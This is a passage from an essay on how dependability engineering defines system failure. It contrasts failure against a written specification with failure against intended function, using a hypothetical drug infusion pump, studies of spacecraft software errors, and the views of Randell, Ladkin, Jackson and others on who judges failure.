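The 1990 vocabulary does not help anyone choose between these meanings. It defines a required function as one "considered necessary to provide a given service", and a service as a set of functions that an organisation offers to a user. We therefore can't identify the pump's required function without knowing the service, or the service without knowing its functions. Del Frate points out that the vocabulary never defines "function" on its own, and concludes that it leaves "required function" undefined.

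The reference to an organisation makes more sense given the text's origin. The IEC prepared it with the International Telecommunication Union, and the second part is about the quality of telecommunications services. A telephone company's service is fairly easy to identify. It is less clear which organisation offers a pump's functions to a patient, because the manufacturer sells the pump to the hospital, and the hospital offers the patient pain relief.

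Del Frate fills the gap with an approach that Rausand and Øien borrowed from design theory, which describes a function as an operation on some input, usually with a verb and a noun. Their example is a safety valve in a chemical plant, whose function is to "close flow of fluid" when an operator sends a signal. The valve fails if the signal arrives and the fluid keeps flowing. Del Frate recognises that such a description isn't enough to decide whether something has failed, because we also need a measure of performance and acceptable limits. For the pump, everyone can agree on "deliver drug on request, up to a daily limit", but they disagree about what number the limit should be.

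The 2015 edition goes further. It defines a required function as one "considered necessary to fulfil a given requirement". That wording leaves "requirement" unexplained, but the notes in Electropedia's entry *required function* (2015) clarify what counts. A required function may be stated or implied, and an implied one is what the purchaser "would be entitled to expect". The term also covers what the item must not do, as well as essential internal functions that the user may never see.

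Two related definitions support the broader reading. Electropedia's entry *requirement* (2015), now marked obsolete, covered any need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory. The IEC has a separate, narrower term, *specified requirement* (2013), listed among Electropedia's terms for conformity assessment, which covers only stated needs and expectations. The IEC used "as required" in its definition of failure, although the narrower term was available.

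The new wording largely closes the gap for omissions. The hospital was surely entitled to expect a pump that keeps air bubbles out of veins, even if the specification never mentions them. The wording also helps with the two doses of 200 units on either side of midnight. We don't need to know what the doctors had in mind to decide whether they were entitled to expect a daily limit to prevent 400 units in an hour. They probably were, although someone still has to judge.

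The repair is weaker for the mistyped limit, because the stated and implied requirements conflict. The hospital stated a limit of 300, but as a buyer of medical equipment it was also entitled to expect a safe dose, and the notes do not rank either requirement above the other. The manufacturer could reasonably reply that a customer who asks for 300 in writing is entitled to 300. But if the usual limit for the drug is 200 everywhere, the hospital could answer that a competent manufacturer should have questioned the number.

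The discovery about weak kidneys is even harder to classify. It isn't obvious that anyone is entitled to expect protection against a danger not yet discovered, so the corrected pump probably performs as required at the 151st unit. After the researchers publish, the hospital may be entitled to expect more, and an identical pump doing the same thing might then count as failing. The current vocabulary therefore falls between the second and third rows of the table, and its exact position depends on what buyers can reasonably expect at the time.

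### How often specifications are at fault

Much of the frequently cited evidence comes from spacecraft. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, examined software errors from the Voyager and Galileo missions. According to a 2017 summary, the study classified 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. "Error" here means a mistake in the software, which is a fault in the terms of the dependability chain. Lutz found that these errors most commonly arose from differences between the documented requirements and those needed for the system to work correctly, and from misunderstandings of how the software connected with the rest of the system.

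Engineers found these errors during integration and system testing, which limits how far the result extends. By that stage, programmers should already have removed many simple coding mistakes while testing the separate modules. Mistakes in requirements and in the connections between modules tend to show up only when the modules are combined, so they probably make up a larger share of this sample than of all the mistakes the programmers made. Testers also found these errors before launch, so the study does not measure what went wrong in space.

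The study is evidence that, on two spacecraft, mismatched requirements were a leading source of the dangerous software errors that survived until system testing. It does not support the broader claim, made in at least one later reading, that over 95% of failures in critical computer systems come from specifications that did not account for the circumstances. The sample contained only software errors, so it cannot show how often hardware is responsible. Also, not every misunderstanding about a connection is a specification fault, since a programmer can misread a correct document.

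In *Out of Control*, a guide to control-system failures first published in 1995, the UK Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 incidents and assigned each to the stage of the system's life in which its primary cause arose. Specification accounted for 44% of them, changes after commissioning for 21%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

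The 44% represents 15 of 34 incidents, though people often cite it as though it described control systems in general. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, the true share could easily lie anywhere between about 30% and 60%. But these incidents had come to a safety regulator's attention, so they would tend to exclude failures that merely stopped a machine. Assigning a single primary cause also involves judgement. If an engineer changes a plant without updating its specification, a resulting incident could plausibly be classed under either specification or changes to the plant.

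Lutz and Mikulski later examined changes to the requirements for the onboard software of seven spacecraft in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, including only changes that followed an anomaly in operation. The journal version, Lutz and Mikulski (2003), draws the cases from an institutional database of anomaly reports and again includes Galileo, along with Mars Global Surveyor and Cassini/Huygens. They were surprised to find that the earlier requirements had rarely been incorrect. Most of the changes added requirements, either to handle rare events or to compensate for hardware that had failed or turned out to be limited.

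This is consistent with the 1993 result because the two studies used different selection criteria. Testing had removed many of the wrong requirements before launch, leaving situations that nobody had covered. The later study included only anomalies that led to a change in requirements, so it cannot show what share of all anomalies had this cause. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that developers of high-integrity systems continue to discover requirements during deployment and beyond, and should stop acting as though they could find them all at the beginning.

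All of these studies are more than twenty years old, and their percentages may not apply to present-day software. They agree only that specifications are a common enough source of trouble to deserve attention. Their results also depend on the definition of "required". Lutz's 1993 study could identify faulty requirements because it compared the documents with what the spacecraft needed. Comparing each finished system only with its own specification would have missed those faults.

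## How can a system meet its specification and still be wrong?

The definitions of failure by specification and by function are easier to compare if we treat each standard as a set of behaviours. A behaviour is a complete record of what passes through the service interface over some period. For the pump, it could list every button press and every delivered unit in one day, with the times. Let S be the set of behaviours that the specification permits, and U the set of behaviours that fit the intended function. Each day of the pump's operation then belongs to one of four groups. The examples use the mistyped specification, which gives a limit of 300 when the doctors want 200.

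| Where the day's behaviour lies | Example | Definition by specification | Definition by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both S and U | The patient asks for 150 units and gets 150 | No failure | No failure |
| In S only | The patient asks for 250 and gets 250 | No failure | Failure |
| In U only | The patient asks for 250 and gets 200 | Failure | No failure |
| In neither | The patient asks for 250 and gets 230 | Failure | Failure |

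A pump's verdict can change from day to day. A pump that follows the mistyped specification is in the first row on days when its patients ask for 200 units or fewer, and in the second on any day when one of them asks for more.

A single day in the second row reveals a specification fault, because the specification permits something that the function rules out. A day in the third row is weaker evidence, because the specification may only be stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the doctors would accept a delay of ten seconds between the button press and the drug, but the specification allows only five. A pump that takes seven seconds violates the specification but still does what the doctors want. The mistyped limit is worse, because it leaves the pump no acceptable response to the 201st request.

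If S lies entirely inside U (S ⊆ U), every system that complies with the specification also delivers correct service. If it doesn't, a compliant system may fail, but won't necessarily. For example, engineers whose specification doesn't mention air bubbles may still fit an air detector because they know what the pump is for. Their pump then handles bubbles correctly even though its specification has a fault.

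Compliant harm can also occur in the first row. The doctors who chose 200 did not know about the danger to patients with weak kidneys, so a 151st unit that harms such a patient belongs to both S and U. Under the definition by function, compliant harm is therefore a failure only when the behaviour lies outside U.

### Four defects

S can extend beyond U for several reasons. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (1985) listed "seven sins" of specification writers, and three matter most here. Silence means that the text does not cover some feature of the problem. Ambiguity means that readers can interpret a feature in at least two ways. Contradiction means that two or more parts of the text define a feature incompatibly.

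The seven sins do not include a requirement that is clear but mistaken. The mistyped limit is such a requirement. It covers the situation, has one meaning and contradicts nothing else in the document, so we need a fourth kind of defect to classify it.

A more extreme example comes from *Correctness by Construction*, a 2020 thread on a mailing list about system safety. The software engineer Michael Jackson asked what "correctness" means in that phrase, and Dewi Daniels answered "compliance with requirements". Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied by describing a client who wants protection against fires and explosions, and a developer whose specification reads "within 0.5 seconds, all flammable entities should be ignited". By Daniels's definition, a system that meets this specification and blows up the building is correct. Ladkin called this anomalous and suggested treating the whole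 phrase as a name, without expecting "correct" to have its usual meaning.

A contradiction has almost the opposite effect on S. Suppose one clause requires the pump to deliver a unit at every button press, and another requires it to stop at 300 units a day. At the 301st press, any response breaks one of the clauses, so S contains no behaviour for that day. Strictly speaking, the pump can't cause compliant harm at that press, because nothing it does there complies. But the manufacturer still has to choose how the pump will respond. If it follows the first clause and a patient dies, the manufacturer's lawyers can still cite that clause as one the pump satisfied.

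Contradictions also undermine formal proofs, because in standard logic contradictory statements imply everything. An engineer could use the two clauses to prove that the pump is safe, whether or not it is. The test S ⊆ U has the same weakness, since contradictory clauses can leave S empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. A useful specification must therefore leave at least one acceptable response to every situation it covers.

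Careful readers can often find contradictions, ambiguities and inputs with no defined response from the specification alone. But checking a list of inputs won't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

### When the specification is silent

Suppose again that the pump's specification never mentions air in the line, and a bubble appears. The contents of S then depend on the convention for handling cases the specification doesn't mention, and people seldom state which convention they are using.

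One convention allows any response to an input the specification doesn't cover. Programmers use it when they give software a pre-condition, which states when others may call it, and promise nothing outside that condition. This keeps specifications short and leaves engineers free to choose a sensible response. But it also puts every response to the bubble in S, including pushing it into the vein. Garnsworthy relies on this convention to conclude that a system which has accepted an uncovered input cannot fail against its specification then or later. Taken literally, this means that if a nurse pressed an undocumented pair of buttons on Monday, the pump could exceed its daily limit on Tuesday and still meet its specification.

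The opposite convention is that nothing is allowed. S then contains no response to the bubble, so the pump violates its specification whatever it does, even if it stops and sounds an alarm or does nothing. This gives people a strong reason to write complete specifications, but it holds the manufacturer responsible for every gap the customer left. A milder version forbids only actions that the document does not list, so the pump may always stop. Stopping would deal with the bubble, but if the drug maintains the patient's blood pressure, the patient could die.

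The remaining convention is to give no verdict. Testers then need a third result besides "pass" and "fail", and they have to ask somebody what the pump should do. Garnsworthy took this position on the case of the computer that gives someone an electric shock.

| Convention for silence | The pump pushes the bubble into the vein | The pump stops and sounds an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | Complies | Complies |
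| Nothing is allowed | Violates | Violates |
| No verdict | Undecided | Undecided |

The definition by function distinguishes the dangerous pump from the safe one, but none of the three conventions does, because the text contains no difference between the two.

The convention affects how investigators explain the failure. If it allows any behavior, the pump complied, and the fault is an omission in the specification. If it allows none, the pump did not comply, and investigators may start looking for a mistake by the engineers who built it. Giving no verdict seems the best choice after an accident, because it avoids claiming either that the pump complied or that it breached the specification. This is less convenient during development, because engineers need to know exactly what S contains to prove that a design complies.

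Specifications outside software can also omit necessary requirements. Ladkin describes a new worker in a bicycle factory whose instructions cover how to fit spokes into hubs, tires onto rims, and wheels onto the frame. He follows them and produces a bicycle with one wheel, which the instructions allow because they don't require all the parts to be present.

### When the specification is ambiguous

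A specification can also be ambiguous. The doctors really do want the original pump limited to "300 units a day", but a day could be a calendar day, from midnight to midnight, or any period of 24 hours. Under the first reading, the pump may deliver 300 units before midnight and 300 more after it, but under the second, it must refuse the 301st unit until enough of the earlier ones are more than 24 hours old.

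The text therefore describes at least two sets of permitted behaviours, one for each reading. The pump complied if its behaviour belongs to all of these sets, and violated the specification if it belongs to none. If the behaviour belongs only to some, compliance depends on the reading, and anyone who claims that the pump complied should say which reading they are using.

| What the pump does | Calendar-day reading | Rolling 24-hour reading | Verdict |
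|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers 100 units every day, evenly spaced, as requested | Permits | Permits | Complied |
| Delivers 301 units between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. | Forbids | Forbids | Violated |
| Delivers 300 units in the six hours before midnight and 300 in the six hours after | Permits | Forbids, from the 301st unit | Unsettled |
| Delivers 300 units in the six hours before midnight and refuses a request at 12:05 a.m. | Forbids | Permits | Unsettled |

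This rule is our own, though part of it has a precedent. Ladkin calls a specification ambiguous if it allows more than one set of system behaviours. He applies a similar test to expectations, and when they are ambiguous, a behaviour outside every set is clearly unacceptable. He finds it harder to define what is acceptable when only some of the sets include a behaviour, and we leave those cases unsettled.

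The last row of the table shows why engineers can't always avoid an ambiguity by choosing the stricter reading. The pump must deliver the drug on request until it reaches the limit, and a patient in pain at 12:05 a.m. is entitled to a dose on one reading but not on the other. The engineers therefore have to ask the doctors which reading they meant. If the specification only set a ceiling, a pump with a rolling limit would satisfy both readings every day except the 25-hour day when the clocks go back, when it would allow 300 units in the first half-hour and 300 in the last.

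The rule also needs to limit which readings of the specification count. Someone determined enough could probably find a reading that permits almost anything, and then almost no behaviour would violate the specification. It seems reasonable to count only readings that a competent person in the field might have adopted before the accident, but deciding which readings qualify takes judgement.

Phrases like "300 units a day" are common because specifications rarely begin as precise documents. Zowghi and Gervasi (2003) write that the first statement of what people want is often informal and perhaps vague. Jackson calls this a "rough sketch", and requirements engineers must then turn it into a correct specification. Because "300 units a day" is good English, a sketch containing it can reach the final document without anyone noticing that it needs more work.

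If the doctors intended a rolling limit, the text is still ambiguous, but under the definition by function the pump fails when it delivers the 301st unit just after midnight. The fault lies in the words "a day" or in the engineers' misinterpretation of them. If the doctors never thought about midnight, U may be just as unclear as S.

### A proof about a refrigerator

In the 1990s Ladkin proved that his refrigerator was correct. He supposed that it contained a microprocessor and wrote a specification that allowed any behaviour at all. Anything the refrigerator did would satisfy it, so the proof took only a few lines. He wanted a counterexample to the philosopher James Fetzer's argument that nobody can prove how a physical system will behave, and to engineers' claims that software could never be perfectly reliable.

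The proof is sound, but a refrigerator can be proved correct in this way and still not keep milk cold. Ladkin then supposed that the refrigerator had no plug, and measured it against a second specification, that it should keep things cold. By that specification it was not correct. Since one object can't both have and lack the same property, "correct" must describe how the refrigerator relates to something else, such as a specification, and not the refrigerator alone.

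Ladkin uses this to criticise the common argument that if a computer system failed and its hardware did not, its software must have. The argument assumes that a system consists only of hardware and software. He prefers to count the specification as a part too, so that we can keep the simple principle that when a whole fails, at least one of its parts has failed. The right conclusion would then be that either the software or the specification was at fault. For the mistyped pump, we can rule out the motor and the program, so the fault is in the specification.

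Calling a document part of a pump may seem odd, and the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues doesn't require it, because a specification can contain a fault without being a component. Ladkin recognises that his principle also needs exceptions, since a system with redundancy can keep working after a part has failed. But his criticism of the argument still holds, because ruling out a hardware failure does not by itself show that a programmer made a mistake.

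Ladkin calls what people expect from a system its "supposed use", which corresponds roughly to U. He does not regard the supposed use as correct or incorrect in itself, because we judge the specification by it. A formal specification can match the supposed use only if it allows no behaviour that the supposed use rules out (S ⊆ U). Ladkin also thinks that the two should describe the same behaviours. Preventing compliant failures does not require this, since the five-second specification does no harm to doctors who would accept ten.

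For some programs, people can write down everything the program is supposed to do. Ladkin's example is a program that calculates the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The greatest common divisor has an exact mathematical definition, and the program has no other task, so the specification can repeat that definition. Robert Boyer and Yuan Yu had used a theorem prover to check the machine code of such a program for a commercial microprocessor. If the chip's design is also proven correct, any wrong answer must be caused by a physical defect.

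An airliner is different, because people may discover parts of its supposed use only in hindsight. If one crashes even though the pilots did everything they should have, people will say that it should not have crashed in those circumstances, thereby stating a part of its supposed use that nobody had written down. Ladkin expects this to happen with any device in even a moderately complex environment.

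U is a less secure standard than S because disappointed users can, in hindsight, present a new wish as something they had wanted all along. Parhami's worry about misguided expectations therefore applies here too. One check is to ask whether the new expectation follows from something people had already accepted. For example, "It should not crash in a crosswind" follows from the general expectation that airliners land safely, but "It should have landed ten minutes earlier" does not.

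### Assumptions about the surroundings

So far the sets have contained only what passes through the pump's interface, but what matters to the patient happens beyond it. Jackson and Pamela Zave based their 1997 article *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* on this point. On her website, Zave summarises the article's message about requirements by saying that the environment is not the most important thing, but that "it is the only thing".

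*Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page based on the article, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine as the computer-based device that developers will build and connect to the environment. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) treats a requirement as a condition on the environment. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that contains enough information for programmers to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

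Suppose the doctors' real requirement is that no patient receives more than 200 milligrams of the drug in a day. The pump can sense only button presses and turns of its motor, not milligrams, so its specification has to use these, and requires it to stop after 200 units. Meeting the specification guarantees the requirement only if each unit contains no more than one milligram. This is a domain assumption, something people take to be true of the environment whether or not anyone builds the pump.

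Zave and Jackson's condition is that the specification and the domain assumptions together must imply the requirement. If we write K for the situations in which the assumptions hold and R for those that satisfy the requirement, the condition is that everything in both S and K is also in R:

S ∩ K ⊆ R

The pump passes, because 200 units of at most one milligram each make at most 200 milligrams. Suppose the hospital pharmacy then changes supplier and the new bags contain two milligrams per unit. The pump stops after 200 units, as its specification requires, but the patient has received 400 milligrams. Nobody would find the mistake by reading the specification, which has not changed. The proof that the specification implies the requirement is still valid, but it depends on each unit containing at most one milligram, so it no longer applies to this ward.

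*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a door whose requirement is to admit only authorised people. A computer cannot sense who is authorised, so its specification is to unlock the door when someone enters a valid password. This works if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret, as they may well do in an office. In a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember their own, the same software still meets its specification but admits unauthorised people.

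Similarly, a proof that aircraft software correctly implements a flight controller does not show that the aircraft will fly well. How well it flies also depends on how engineers tuned the controller and how the controller interacts with the airframe.

Whether the pump with the stronger drug has failed depends on where we draw its boundary. If its function is to stop at 200 units, it delivered correct service, and the failure belongs to the larger system of pump, pharmacy and ward. If its function is to keep the dose below 200 milligrams, the pump failed, and the unwarranted assumption about the drug is a specification fault. Investigators can choose between these classifications more easily if the assumption was written down. They would turn their attention to the pharmacy if a label read "for bags of one milligram per unit only", and to the manufacturer if the manual never mentioned strength.

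Developers can also satisfy the condition too easily by assuming too much. If they assume that no patient will ask for more than 200 units, a pump with no limit meets the requirement. Every domain assumption therefore needs its own evidence, which can go out of date. A chapter by Cliff Jones and Brian Randell in *Structure for Dependability* (Besnard, Gacek and Jones, 2006) repeats Lehman's observation that deploying a computer system usually changes the human system around it. For example, nurses who trust the pump to enforce the limit may stop keeping their own tally. If the designers had counted on that tally as a second check, deploying the pump would have made their assumption false.

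### Jones's formal account

Jones, who works on formal methods at Newcastle, published a formal basis for the terms "fault", "error" and "failure" in 2003. He first defines what a system is, then considers how systems relate to each other, especially when one system generates another. He uses these ideas to define the three terms.

Jones wanted a formal specification to avoid arbitrary judgements of failure, according to Velykienė (2013) in *Applications of Dependable Computing Concepts to National Infrastructure Systems*, a thesis he supervised. Velykienė gives the example of a power plant that shuts down for scheduled maintenance. A customer who doesn't know about the schedule may call this a failure, although the plant's design requires such stops. If the customer and the plant's operator can both consult a precise specification that includes the stops, they have less to argue about.

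In an informal explanation in Besnard and colleagues' book, Jones and Randell say that a system, unlike a mathematical function, has internal state. The square root of nine is always three, but a pump's response to a button press depends on how many units it has already delivered. They define an error as an unintended internal state that could cause a failure.

The word "unintended" is necessary. If an error were any state from which further requests could lead to a failure, the pump with the 8-bit register would contain an error when it left the factory, since 301 requests in a day would always make it fail. The chain would then no longer distinguish a dormant fault from an error. The definition works better if we compare the state with the pump's history, so that the error begins only when the register's total becomes wrong.

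The pump with the mistyped limit has no error and no failure when judged against its own specification, but the overdose can still be classified. Jones is interested in systems that generate other systems, and he and Randell allow a failure in one system to become a fault in another that it creates. For example, a development department's failure can become a fault in a product it installs. The people who wrote the pump's specification also form a system. That system failed when they handed over a document with the wrong limit, and its failure became a fault in the pump.

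Someone who measures failure only against a specification can therefore still find a failure in the process that produced the pump. But the specification's writers can have failed only if they too had a specification to meet. That specification would have to be something like "write down the limit that the doctors want", which makes the doctors' intention the standard again.

Jones and Randell seem to accept this. They define failure as a deviation from the intended function in one part of the chapter and from the specification in another, and they allow that a specification may exist partly, or even only, in the minds of users and owners. If S can include what people have in mind, it comes much closer to U, and the two definitions will usually classify the same events as failures. The disadvantage is that nobody can simply look up what S requires, as they could with a formal specification.

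### The missing set

All of these methods take U, or part of it, as given. Easterbrook distinguishes checking that a program satisfies its specification from checking that people have found all the relevant requirements and domain properties. The first check can be entirely objective and perhaps automatic.

Writing U down as well only moves the problem, as Meyer (2019) explains in *Are my requirements complete?*. To check that a specification is complete, we would need a more general description of everything that the people involved want and everything that the environment imposes, and then we would have to ask whether that description was complete. He dismisses as useless an IEEE standard's criterion that a specification is complete if it includes "all requirements". He thinks more concrete kinds of completeness are worth checking, but none of them can show that nobody forgot a requirement.

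Formal specifications also depend on informal language for their meaning. Zave and Jackson use the term "designation" for an informal explanation of what a basic formal term refers to in the real world. Someone has to explain in ordinary words what counts as a unit or a day, and no later proof will reveal a mistake in that explanation.

In a column that egdaylight quotes on a blog, Nancy Leveson, who helped investigate the Therac-25 accidents, writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that "virtually all" accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The studies of spacecraft and industrial control systems are too small and selective to establish "virtually all". Her point about verification does not depend on that claim, because a proof compares one description with another, and both may be wrong about the patient.

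Even if the doctors wrote a careful account of what they wanted, the nurses, the hospital's managers and the patient might each have written a different one. Logic can show where those accounts conflict, but someone still has to decide which of them is U.

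## Who decides that a failure has happened?

People who want different things from the pump may also disagree about whether it has failed. Randell's theory accounts for this disagreement. In it, a question about failure always involves three systems: the system itself, its environment, and a judgemental system that decides whether what the first system did, or omitted to do, was a failure.

### Systems come in threes

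In a 2008 talk, Randell explained that he had deliberately chosen "judgemental system" as a broad term. It can mean a circuit that detects failures while a machine is running, a person holding a copy of the specification, or a court of enquiry that meets long afterwards. He relied on judges because he thought it was normally impractical to list a system's possible failures beforehand. He also thought the specification could not always take a judge's place, since it may be missing, incomplete, inaccurate or disputed, and is often "part of the problem".

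Suppose the pump with the mistyped limit delivers a 201st unit. Four judges might rule on it as follows.

| Judge | Standard | Verdict | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitoring circuit inside the pump | The limit of 300, copied from the specification | No failure | At once |
| A technician with the specification | The limit of 300 | No failure | That afternoon |
| A doctor reading the pump's log | The limit of 200 that the doctors meant | Failure | The next morning |
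| An inquest | Medical practice and expert evidence | Probably a failure | Months later |

A system can fail without anyone judging that it has. In his 2004 talk, Randell said that a system may fail if some other system judges that it has, or "could in principle have made" that judgement. An overdose from the pump can therefore be a failure even if nobody notices it. But the possible judges can't include every judge we could imagine, because we could always imagine one who would call anything the pump does a failure. Anyone who says that the pump failed should therefore also say whose judgement they are using.

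Judges can fail too. If the monitoring circuit in the pump with the 8-bit register also had an 8-bit counter, it would report that all was well at the 301st unit. A technician who compared this report with the amount of drug left in the bag would conclude that the monitor had failed, and somebody else might later find that the technician had misread the bag. Randell allows for a higher judge above each judge and doesn't name a last one. In practice people stop when the appeals run out or nobody will pay for another inquiry, even though the last verdict may be wrong.

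People can disagree about whether something has failed even when they have the same facts. Del Frate describes a steel trailer barrel for hauling chemicals. Bacteria had severely corroded the inside, but the barrel had not leaked. The engineer who investigated it called this a failure. Other engineers later reviewed his case and concluded that the barrel was still functioning properly. They disagreed because he was judging the condition of the steel while they were judging whether the barrel could hold fluid, so further tests would not have settled the matter.

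Other disagreements come from missing evidence. In *Failures*, Randell and Koutny (2007) introduced a notation for recording how complex systems behaved, or the evidence that people are gathering about that behaviour. Judges who share a standard could use such a record to find where their accounts of an accident differ. People may also be talking about different systems without realising it. In their chapter in Besnard and colleagues' book, Jones and Randell warn that this leads to fruitless disagreement, especially about human organisations, whose boundaries may depend mainly on the observer.

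In *Introduction*, Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury apply dependability theory to groups of people who work with computers, and conclude that failure in such groups is a kind of judgement rather than a kind of behaviour. They write that computer engineers assume that an unambiguous specification exists and that all competent observers will agree on whether a system has departed from it. Neither assumption holds for people's work, where observers may legitimately disagree about whether a failure has happened.

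In an example from their hospital studies, consultants often forgot to order drugs for chemotherapy sessions, so a nurse would check the day before and, if necessary, place an unsigned order, which the pharmacy later replaced with a signed prescription. An auditor who compared this with the prescribing rules could say that the ordering process had failed, while a very ill patient who would otherwise have had to come back another day could say that it had worked.

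Judges may also have an interest in the result. In *Program Specification*, Morgan (2020) quotes a 2020 message in which Randell says that the environment is sometimes also the judge. The nurses, for example, are part of the pump's environment, and one of them may have loaded the wrong bag. Dobson and colleagues mention a politician who has fought for funding for a new system and needs people to judge it a success, even if that means changing the criteria.

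Randell's account explains how such verdicts can differ but doesn't establish whose should take priority. Other engineers have been more willing to choose a judge or a standard.

### The customer as judge

In *What Is Software Failure?*, Chillarege (1996) argued that the customer decides whether software has failed. He started from Laprie's 1992 definition of failure as a departure from the specification. He thought this definition worked well for hardware, which tends to have reasonable specifications, but caused "major confusion" for software, because many software products had no detailed specification and their customers didn't expect one. He proposed that software fails when it doesn't meet the customer's expectation or the customer cannot do useful work with it, or both.

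Chillarege supported this with data from customer call centres, which traditionally sorted problems by whether somebody had to correct a programming fault. About 10% of problems required such a correction. The other 90% concerned matters such as installation, configuration, use and compatibility with other products. On the traditional view, only the 10% involved software failures, but on his definition the rest may count as failures too.

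The figures come from a short commentary that doesn't say which companies, products or years they cover. They count only problems that customers reported, so they leave out people who gave up without calling. They also don't measure how often software meets its specification and still disappoints people. The mistyped limit would not clearly belong to either group, because somebody has to change the program even though the programmers made no mistake.

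Chillarege saw it as an advantage that developers would have "no concept of a specification to hide under". He accepted that what counted as a failure would change as technology changed and customers learned more. In 1978 Randell and colleagues had rejected users' expectations as the test of failure for much the same reason, since people can get used to a computer that loses their work. The second half of Chillarege's definition partly answers this objection because it covers users who cannot do useful work, and someone whose work has disappeared may be unable to do any, however little she expected of the computer.

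His definition has no comparable protection against expecting too much, so Parhami's objection to the word "expected" applies to it. A company might still want to record a complaint from a patient who thought a painkiller would cure the disease, since the complaint may show that the leaflet is misleading. But an inquest should not base its verdict on what the patient believed about the drug.

### Contented customers and overloaded trucks

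In *Failures and related topics*, Yellman (1999) raised the opposite problem, that customers may expect too little. According to Del Frate's *Failure of Engineering Artifacts* (2012), Yellman, who worked at Boeing, agreed that customers' expectations should come first, but held that a product has failed if it demonstrably performs below its specification, even if customers think it has met their expectations.

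Suppose the pump's specification requires a backup battery that lasts eight hours, but the battery lasts only five. The ward always keeps the pump plugged in, so nobody notices and everyone is content. It makes sense to follow Yellman and record a failure, because patients will need the missing three hours in a long power cut.

Yellman's rule works less well when the specification is wrong. The pump that a lucky bug stops at 200 performs below its specification of 300, but the doctors are content because it does what they wanted. Yellman's argument shows that satisfied customers don't prove that a product works, but not that a product works whenever it meets its specification.

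In *The concept of failure in reliability engineering*, Nieuwhof (1984) took account of how people use a product. He distinguished equipment failure, in which a product doesn't perform its intended function under the conditions its designers specified, from mission failure, in which it doesn't do what somebody needed, whatever the conditions. Del Frate reports Nieuwhof's example of a one-ton truck that collapses when someone loads it with 25 tons. The collapse is a mission failure but not an equipment failure, and Nieuwhof wrote that "we should not talk about a truck failure".

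The distinction also applies to a complaint by the mountaineer Neal Mueller, whose iPod stopped playing as he climbed Mount Everest. Apple's specification gave a maximum operating altitude of 3,000 metres. Mueller was disappointed, so the iPod failed by Chillarege's definition, but in Nieuwhof's terms only the mission failed.

Engineers don't consistently use the word "failure" this way. Del Frate cites investigators who called a crane's collapse a failure although the loads were almost two and a half times what its design had to withstand. Others said a silo had failed after somebody overfilled it with liquid instead of forage.

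Letting manufacturers state the conditions also carries a risk. If the pump's manual limited its use to patients who request no more than 200 units a day, the manufacturer could call every overdose a mission failure. A court rejected a rather similar defence from the maker of an electric wheelchair. The stated conditions should at least fit the use people buy the product for, and designers often have to go further. Del Frate notes that engineers recognise a duty to reduce harm from misuse, and may treat protection against it as an implicit need of the user.

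For the mistyped pump, Nieuwhof's distinction changes little, because a request for a 201st unit is an ordinary operating condition.

### Does hindsight do all the work?

Many of Randell's judges reach their verdicts after the event, and according to the 2004 taxonomy, failures can be disputable. A serious objection is that if a judge can decide after an accident what the function was, the judge can say of any harmful behaviour that the function excluded it and the specification should have too. Every harm would then count as a failure, and saying that a pump failed would tell us only that the patient was hurt.

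Del Frate and his co-authors made a related criticism. They required a definition of failure to exclude things that aren't failures, and found one of the definitions they assessed too permissive because it classed any structure that fell short of expectations "in even the smallest way" as a failure. They worried that premature claims of failure during development would discourage people from working to prevent real failures.

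The definition by function does exclude harms that people considered beforehand and accepted. If the doctors chose a drug knowing that it makes one patient in ten feel sick, nobody can honestly say afterwards that the sickness means the pump failed. The objection is much stronger for harms that nobody had considered, such as the two doses on either side of midnight, especially since people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

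One remedy is to name the judge in advance. The hospital's contract might say that three pharmacists will rule on any disputed dose, so that neither side can look for a friendlier judge after an accident. Hindsight could still influence the pharmacists, so they could examine the pump's log before learning what happened to the patient. If they approved the log and then condemned it on hearing of a death, the outcome would clearly have changed their verdict.

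An automatic monitor avoids hindsight because its designers choose its standard before the pump runs. But it can detect only the failures they thought of. Randell turned to judges because people can't normally list every possible failure. Naming a judge settles who decides, but the judge still needs a standard for what counts as a failure.

Reasonable expectations provide a standard for deciding whether a failure has happened. The 2015 IEC vocabulary already includes what a purchaser would be entitled to expect, and a judge can often establish this from evidence that existed before the accident: the manual, the advertising, how competing pumps behave and what hospitals normally do. Mueller's expectation would fail this test because Apple had published the altitude limit, and so would the patient's expectation of a cure. The hospital would have a good case about the doses around midnight if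 most other pumps already limited the dose over any 24 hours, and a weaker one if none did. Experts will still disagree in borderline cases, and knowing the outcome may influence them too, but having to argue from facts that predate the accident answers most of the objection.

In negligence cases, courts commonly use a different test, asking whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the harm. That is a sensible way to decide who should pay, but it doesn't work well as a test of failure. Del Frate describes the crashes of two Comet airliners in 1954 as a milestone in the understanding of metal fatigue. Even if nobody could have foreseen those fractures, the aircraft still failed, because everyone had agreed beforehand that an airliner should stay in one piece. The standard has to exist before the accident, but people need not have foreseen how a system would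 violate it.

Safety inquiries can use hindsight more freely, because they usually aim to prevent the next accident. The Dutch Safety Board and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, for example, say that establishing blame or liability isn't their job. Once researchers have discovered the danger to patients with weak kidneys, an inquiry should recommend a lower limit for those patients, whether or not it concludes that the earlier pumps failed.

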